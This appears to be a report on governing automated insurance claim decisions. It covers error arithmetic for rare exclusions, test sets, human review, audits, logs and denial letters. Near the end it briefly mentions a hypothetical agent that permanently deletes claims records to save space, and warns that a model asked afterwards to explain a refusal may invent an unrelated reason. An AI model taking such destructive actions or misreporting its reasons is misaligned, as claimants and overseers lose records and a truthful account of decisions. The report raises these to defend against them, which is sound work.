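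From 10 December 2026, Australia's amended Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. The Act gives decisions affecting rights under a contract as an example, so the requirement appears to cover insurance claims. The Act doesn't give customers a right to a human decision, and few people read a privacy policy before they make a claim.

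The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members regulate insurers around the world, published an application paper on AI in July 2025. Like EIOPA's opinion, the paper applies existing principles, including fair and timely claims handling, and recommends supervision in proportion to the risk. It can influence national regulators, but claimants cannot enforce it.

### Three ways to protect a claimant

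The table shows how the main approaches would treat a program that refuses a hospital cash claim on the grounds that an exclusion applies or a deadline has passed.

| Rules | Must a person make the refusal? | What else protects the claimant? |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on AI denials | Usually not, because the refusal doesn't concern medical necessity | Appeal rights, depending on the type of policy |
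| US model bulletin | No | Existing claims law, and the insurer's duty to answer regulators' questions |
| EU data protection law | Yes, unless there is explicit consent or a suitable law, because the claim uses health data | Where automation is allowed, human intervention, an explanation and a right to contest |
| UK rules | Usually yes for health data, with a wider exception for insurance purposes | Fair claims rules, a right to contest and a free ombudsman |
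| Australian rules | No | Fair claims rules, a free complaints service and disclosure of automated decisions |

A rule that only a person may deny a claim is easy for patients to understand and for regulators to check, since they can ask for the reviewer's name and qualifications. It also focuses on wrongful denials, the errors that can leave someone without treatment. Many American health insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, so they evidently consider it affordable.

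But the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that a human reviewer will correct most errors. The rule also favors approval, because only denials need staff time. That may be desirable for small claims, but it could increase the false approvals that models already tend to make.

If insurers have a duty to govern and document their AI, they can catch the 180-day error before it affects anyone. A single test claim for a visit on the last permitted day would expose it. The duty also covers wrong approvals and underpayments, which a rule about denials does not, and it applies to car insurance as well as health insurance.

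The weakness of this oversight is that insurers usually decide for themselves which models are high-risk and what counts as adequate testing. They can produce extensive documentation without changing how they pay claims. Imsirovic warned the NAIC working group that a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control. He would ask for an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. The regulator normally keeps insurers' answers confidential, so claimants can't use them.

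A right to contest a decision involves the person who often knows the facts best. The police officer can explain that the bite came from their son, and a policyholder can produce the email that proves the date of a visit. The right also gives individuals a remedy without requiring them to prove a fault in the whole system.

This protection depends on people using it, and few Medicare Advantage patients appeal a denial. A successful challenge also doesn't correct the same error in other claims. The cases on symbolic review matter because an insurer can try to avoid the European and British rights by adding a person to every decision.

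Regulators can rely less on complaints by examining denials themselves. Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania have given their insurance regulators more direct access to information about denied claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*. With that access, a regulator could check denials that nobody appealed and order the insurer to reopen similar ones. A fine alone may achieve less, because large health insurers can easily afford it.

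## What should be shown before an automated decision is relied on?

When few claims fall under an exclusion, a claims system can be accurate overall and still be wrong in most of its denials. An insurer therefore needs more than an accuracy score before relying on it to refuse claims.

### Why rare exclusions lead to false denials

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and an exclusion applies to 300 of them. Its system correctly classifies 95% of the excluded claims and 95% of the covered ones. It therefore denies 285 excluded claims, but it also denies 485 of the 9,700 covered claims, so 63% of its 770 denials are wrong.

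The system's overall accuracy is still 95%. A program that paid every claim without reading it would score 97%.

If an exclusion applies to a share *s* of claims, and the system has the same error rate *e* on both kinds, the share of its denials that are false is:

**e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)s]**

The table shows how this changes for 10,000 claims and a 5% error rate.

| Share of claims excluded | Correct denials | False denials | Share of denials that are false |
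|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 3% | 285 | 485 | 63% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

A supplier that tests its system on claims where half are excluded can truthfully report that 95% of the denials were correct. An insurer with 3% excluded claims could buy the same system and find that most of its denials are wrong. The insurer should ask for separate error rates on covered and excluded claims, and apply them to its own mix of claims.

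If accuracy rose to 99% on both kinds of claim, a quarter of the denials would still be wrong. To cut that share to 5% while catching 285 exclusions, the system could wrongly deny only 15 of the 9,700 covered claims, or about one in 650.

This arithmetic assumes that every covered claim is equally likely to be wrongly denied, which is unrealistic. A system is unlikely to mistake an office worker's pneumonia for an injury from police service. Most mistakes will affect people whose claims resemble excluded ones, such as the police officer whose son bit them on the ankle. The total number of false denials may be well below 485, but the officer's risk is much higher than 5%.

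### How many test claims are enough?

Suppose a system makes no mistakes on *n* independent test claims. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If an insurer checks 300 claims and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. It would need 3,000 claims without a mistake to support a rate below 0.1%. To show that the system misjudges fewer than one covered claim in 650, the insurer would need nearly 2,000 covered claims without a mistake.

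Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same question applies to a claims test, because testers who compared only the yes-or-no decisions could report no errors even if half the payment amounts were wrong.

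One mistake in 300 claims raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. After correcting the fault, the insurer needs to retest on new claims, because the developers have already seen the answers to the first set.

The claims also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the firefighter's claim mostly test one judgment 300 times. The 3,780 claims in *InsClaimBench* all come from 375 base claims, so they provide less evidence than 3,780 unrelated claims would.

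A random sample contains too few examples of rare clauses. If the insurer with 3% exclusions drew 300 claims at random, about nine would be exclusions. A system that got all nine right could still be missing up to 28% of exclusions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which explains the rule to drug safety staff, applies it separately to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. Insurers should apply it separately to each type of clause, because GPT-5.6-Sol was right about 95% of the time on average across rules but wrong 44% of the time on one property exclusion.

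The hospital cash policy has six clauses that need testing: the four excluded activities, the age limit and the wellness condition. To support an error rate below 1% on each, an insurer would need 300 claims that the clause defeats and 300 that it narrowly fails to defeat. That makes 3,600 claims, even though the contract takes only a few minutes to read. Few insurers have seen 300 skydiving injuries, so most would have to make up many of the test claims.

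The insurer can reasonably reduce the number of test claims. If ordinary code compares the ages, a few claims around the limit are enough to test it, but the insurer must still check a sample of documents to see how reliably the system reads birth dates. The insurer could also test the four activities together because they share the same wording. This is riskier, because a model may confuse being a police officer with being injured through police work, a confusion that doesn't arise with skydiving.

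### A test set for the hospital cash policy

An insurer can estimate how often a system fails by testing it on a large sample of claims. To find out where it fails, the insurer can write pairs of claims, one just inside and one just outside each limit in the policy, and test the system on those.

The nine sample claims by Kant and colleagues don't test the exact age limit or the six-month deadline. None of the claimants is 80, and none of the claims gives the date of the wellness visit itself. A program that set the age limit at 81 and ignored the deadline could get all nine right.

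In the pairs below, the policy took effect on 1 January 2026. Unless the table gives different facts, the policyholder is 50, had the wellness visit in March and confirmed it in April. The policy has no exceptions, so the last pair adds an invented one that covers tandem jumps with a qualified instructor.

| Clause | The insurer should pay | The insurer should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | One-day stay the day before the 80th birthday | One-day stay on the 80th birthday |
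| Deadline for the visit | Visit on 1 July, pneumonia in October | Visit on 2 July, pneumonia in October |
| Deadline for confirmation | Confirmation on Monday 3 August, pneumonia in October | Confirmation on Tuesday 4 August, pneumonia in October |
| Pending condition | No visit, pneumonia in May | No visit, pneumonia in October |
| Police exclusion | Officer bitten by their son at home | Officer bitten by a suspect during an arrest |
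| Exception for tandem jumps | Leg broken in a tandem jump | Leg broken in a solo jump |

The claims about deadlines involve pneumonia in October. A May claim would be payable even if the policyholder later missed the deadline, so it wouldn't test the calculation.

Two more claims need a different kind of answer. In one, the file describes a firefighter's burns but not where the fire was. The system should ask whether the firefighter was on duty before paying or refusing. In the other, discussed earlier, the patient turns 80 during a ten-day stay. The system should report both readings of the age clause and recommend paying $2,000 rather than $800.

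These answers follow the contract's wording, New York's rule on weekend deadlines, and the usual rule that ambiguity favours the policyholder. New York's statutes on age limits and warranties could change some of the refusals to payments, so a lawyer has to settle the answers before anyone runs the test. If two lawyers disagree, the insurer has probably found another ambiguous clause, which it can reword in the next edition of the policy.

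A system should get credit for a pair only if both answers are right, since one that refuses every police officer's claim will still get half of the police pair right. Testers should also check that judgments the changed fact shouldn't affect stay the same. In *InsClaimBench*, GPT-5.6-Sol changed about one in ten of the broader judgments that should have stayed the same when a fact changed.

These 14 claims are useful for finding faults, particularly if the insurer withholds some from the supplier so that the supplier can't adjust the system to pass them. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish the system's error rate, because the claims are too few and weren't chosen at random.

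### Scoring reasons and amounts

Kant and colleagues told the models in their direct test to answer only "Yes", "No" or "I do not know", without reasoning. That made scoring simple, but it hid some mistakes. A model that refused the skydiver's claim in Query 6 because it wrongly treated the proof of the visit as late would still have been marked correct.

A better test marks the decision, the reason and the amount separately. The reason should name the clause and the facts that trigger it. The amount matters for the patient who turns 80 in hospital, because a yes-or-no test would count an $800 payment as correct when the insurer owes $2,000.

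*InsClaimBench* suggests that an insurer that investigates only wrong decisions would miss a lot of faulty reasoning. Among property claims where GPT-5.6-Sol reached the right decision despite some rule error, it misjudged the troublesome exclusion 43.91% of the time, almost exactly its rate across all property claims.

The results should list false denials, underpayments, false approvals and undecided claims separately. Otherwise a system could appear more accurate by leaving difficult claims undecided. Sending a claim to a person is right when a fact is missing, but an unnecessary referral takes up staff time and delays the payment.

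### Dividing the work between software and people

The table compares four arrangements for the insurer with 10,000 claims and 3% exclusions. It assumes that people correct every mistake in the files they read, which is far too optimistic.

| Arrangement | Files people read | False denials left | False approvals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 0 | 485 | 15 |
| Software approves, and people decide the rest | 770 | 0 | 15 |
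| Software refers 1,000 doubtful claims containing half its mistakes | 1,000 | About 240 | 7 or 8 |
| Software decides everything, and people audit 300 approvals and 300 denials | 600 | About 300 | About 15 |

Letting the system approve claims but allowing only a person to deny them protects claimants most, and 92% of claims are still approved without waiting for a person. More realistic reviewers would catch fewer of the false denials. If they corrected only 45.5% of them, as the most experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, about 264 false denials would remain.

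The arrangement also costs the insurer $12,000, because the software approves 15 excluded claims at $800 each and nobody reads them. Reading all the approved files would probably cost more. But the number of wrongly approved claims could grow if people learn what the software looks for. A firefighter who knows that the software approves claims that say "burned at a barbecue" has a reason to write that. For larger claims, where one false approval could cost as much as hundreds of small ones, a person should check approvals too.

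"Approval" also has to mean paying everything the insurer owes, since an underpayment is a partial denial.

Reviewers who see only flagged claims can't tell the insurer what the software misses. They may also become less careful as the software improves. If 19 out of 20 recommended denials are right, a reviewer can get used to agreeing and miss the one that is wrong. The insurer can counter both problems by also giving reviewers ordinary approved claims and claims whose correct answer it already knows, without marking which are which.

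Referring uncertain claims to a human reviewer works only if the software flags the claims it gets wrong. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and a program that counts six months as 180 days will not flag the resulting errors as uncertain. In the table, about 240 people receive false denials that no reviewer has read.

Fixed rules make better triggers for referral. The insurer could send a claim to a person if:

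- a necessary fact is missing, or two documents disagree about it
- a date falls within a few days of a deadline, or the policyholder is 79 or 80
- the decision depends on a term such as "accidental" or "indirectly"
- the model changes its answer when the question has different wording

These rules will refer many claims that the software would have decided correctly. They are most useful as an extra check on automatic approvals. A claim that triggers none of them can still be wrongly denied.

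Random audits come too late to prevent a wrong decision, but they measure both false denials and false approvals. In the example, an audit of 300 denials would find about 189 false ones, which should be enough to stop any system. An audit of 300 approvals would probably find no errors, because only 15 of 9,230 are false. That result would support the conclusion that less than 1% of approvals are false, which is at most about 92 claims.

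An insurer can combine these arrangements. For a policy like the hospital cash policy, the evidence favours letting software approve straightforward claims, having people review every possible denial and every claim that triggers a referral rule, and auditing a random sample of both outcomes.

### A working example of auditing both outcomes

The United States has audited both payments and denials of unemployment insurance since 2001. Trained investigators take random samples each week and reconstruct how the state handled each case, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the US workers' rights organisation NELP, says states must take part and that the programme aims to find system-wide problems so that states can prevent future errors. The programme was still running in December 2025, when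 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* gave states guidelines for completing that year's samples.

Most states check at least 480 payments a year, and the ten with the fewest claims check at least 360. Each state also samples 150 denials of each of three types: those based on whether the person had earned enough to qualify, on why they left their job, and on other matters such as whether they were available for work. An insurer could copy this by sampling denials separately for each type of clause. Finding no errors in a sample of 150 suggests an error rate below 2%, so a sample this size can reveal a bad system but is too small to show that a system is excellent.

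For every error, the investigators record the cause, who was responsible and at what point it was detected. For wrong payments, they also record the correct amount. The programme calculates one rate for all wrongful denials and another that excludes those the agency or an appeal had already corrected. An insurer that calculated both rates could see from the difference how many of its wrongful denials its own corrections and appeals catch.

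The audits have weaknesses. In the U.S. Department of Labor's 2024 figures, investigators had no interview with the claimant for 41% to 56% of the denials they sampled, depending on the type of denial. An investigator who relies only on the agency's file may repeat the agency's mistake.

Michigan was also part of this programme when its MiDAS software was making tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings. Those findings led the state to demand back money it had already paid out, so the programme's samples of new payments and new denials may have missed them. An insurer's audit should cover every kind of decision its software can make, including fraud flags and demands for repayment.

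### What makes a human review real?

Imsirovic told regulators in an August talk that a reviewer needs information, time and authority. The minutes, published by the NAIC (2026), give these only as general principles, but an insurer can check each of them.

Reviewers should see the original documents as well as the software's recommendation. It also helps if they sometimes decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, because the insurer can then measure how much it influences them.

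An insurer that promises human review should be able to show that it employs enough people to do it. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing the 770 flagged claims in the example would take about 190 hours. At the 1.2 seconds per claim alleged at Cigna, it would take about 15 minutes.

Authority means reviewers can change a result without harming their own position. A target like the one alleged at naviHealth undermines that authority, and so does a rule that reviewers must explain their decision in writing only when they disagree. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would treat both choices equally.

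Imsirovic asked for an example of a person changing a result. That is a useful test, but a company could reuse the same example for years. He also told the regulators to look for a pattern, which is harder to fake.

The share of recommendations that reviewers overturn is a useful first measure, but only alongside an independent audit. Reviewers who overturn 5% of recommended denials may be catching nearly every mistake or hardly any. If the audit finds that 63% of the recommendations were wrong, a 5% overturn rate shows that the review isn't working.

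Imsirovic applied a similar standard to monitoring. When a company finds that a model's results are getting worse, he expects it to adjust a threshold, restrict how staff use the model or add human review. He also warned that a tool can spread gradually after a successful pilot, with the company realising only later that it never changed the surrounding process. A summary tool that insurers introduced to save reading time could become the main basis for denials in this way, without anyone deciding that it should.

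### Logs, updates and a way to stop

Nobody can audit a decision without a record of how the insurer made it. For each claim, the insurer should log the model and policy versions, the instructions to the model, the documents it received, the facts it extracted, the clauses it applied and its answer. The insurer should also record who reviewed the result, what they saw and what they changed, and keep the system's settings. Policyholder lawyers argue in Law360 that an insurer's limits on how it uses AI may themselves conflict with court decisions on good faith.

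The supplier may update the model without telling the insurer. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes will require a new test, but said insurers can find it hard to get testing rights and notice of updates into their contracts. An insurer without those rights can run its fourteen boundary claims every week, which costs almost nothing, and investigate if any answer changes. If an answer changes, or the supplier announces a new version, the insurer should repeat the larger tests before it relies on the system again.

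Changes the insurer makes can matter as much. Imsirovic described tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, without retraining. An insurer that gives the same model new documents, tools or permissions therefore has a different system to test.

Named people should be able to stop the system immediately. Once it is stopped, claims should go to human handlers, so the insurer needs a plan for the extra work. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator at the meeting, compared such planning with preparing for the sudden loss of a key employee.

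Some actions are much harder to reverse than others. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to save space. Imsirovic said the approval an agent needs should depend on the action, since looking something up differs from changing cover or making a payment. An agent whose job is to read claim files does not need the ability to delete them.

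Storing dates as data in the log makes it easier for an insurer to find past refusals that it needs to reopen. Suppose an insurer discovers that its program has been counting six months as 180 days. A simple search will find every refusal where the wellness visit took place after day 180 but before the true deadline, and the insurer can reopen those claims without waiting for anyone to appeal. If the log contains only the phrase "wellness condition not met", someone will have to read every refusal.

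### A denial letter that the customer can check

A useful denial letter gives the clause, the facts and the connection between them. For the claim in the test set where the visit was a day late, it might read:

> We have refused your claim for your hospital stay from 5 to 9 October 2026. Section 1.3 of your policy requires a wellness visit no later than six months after the policy took effect. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so the last day for the visit was 1 July. Your clinic's letter of 10 July gives the date of the visit as 2 July. If you visited the clinic on or before 1 July, we will pay $800 once you send us proof. We found no other reason to refuse the claim. Software recommended this decision, and Maria Lopez made it after reading your file. You can call the number below to ask for a review by a different person.

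The policyholder can compare each statement with a document or a calendar. If the clinic wrote the wrong date, they know what to ask it to correct. They also learn from the sentence about other reasons that a successful appeal won't lead to a second denial on a new ground.

The letter should also prompt the reviewer to reconsider the refusal. Once the insurer has written that it is refusing $800 because a visit was one day late, someone may ask whether that day materially increased the risk of pneumonia. The refusal could well fail on that point under New York law.

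The explanation of a refusal has to come from the log of the decision. If the insurer instead asks a language model to explain the refusal afterwards, the model may produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the result.

The same format would expose a weak refusal under an exclusion. To refuse the firefighter's claim for burns, the insurer would have to name the document that shows the fire happened at work. If the file contained no such document, the handler couldn't complete the letter and would have to ask the policyholder where the fire happened.
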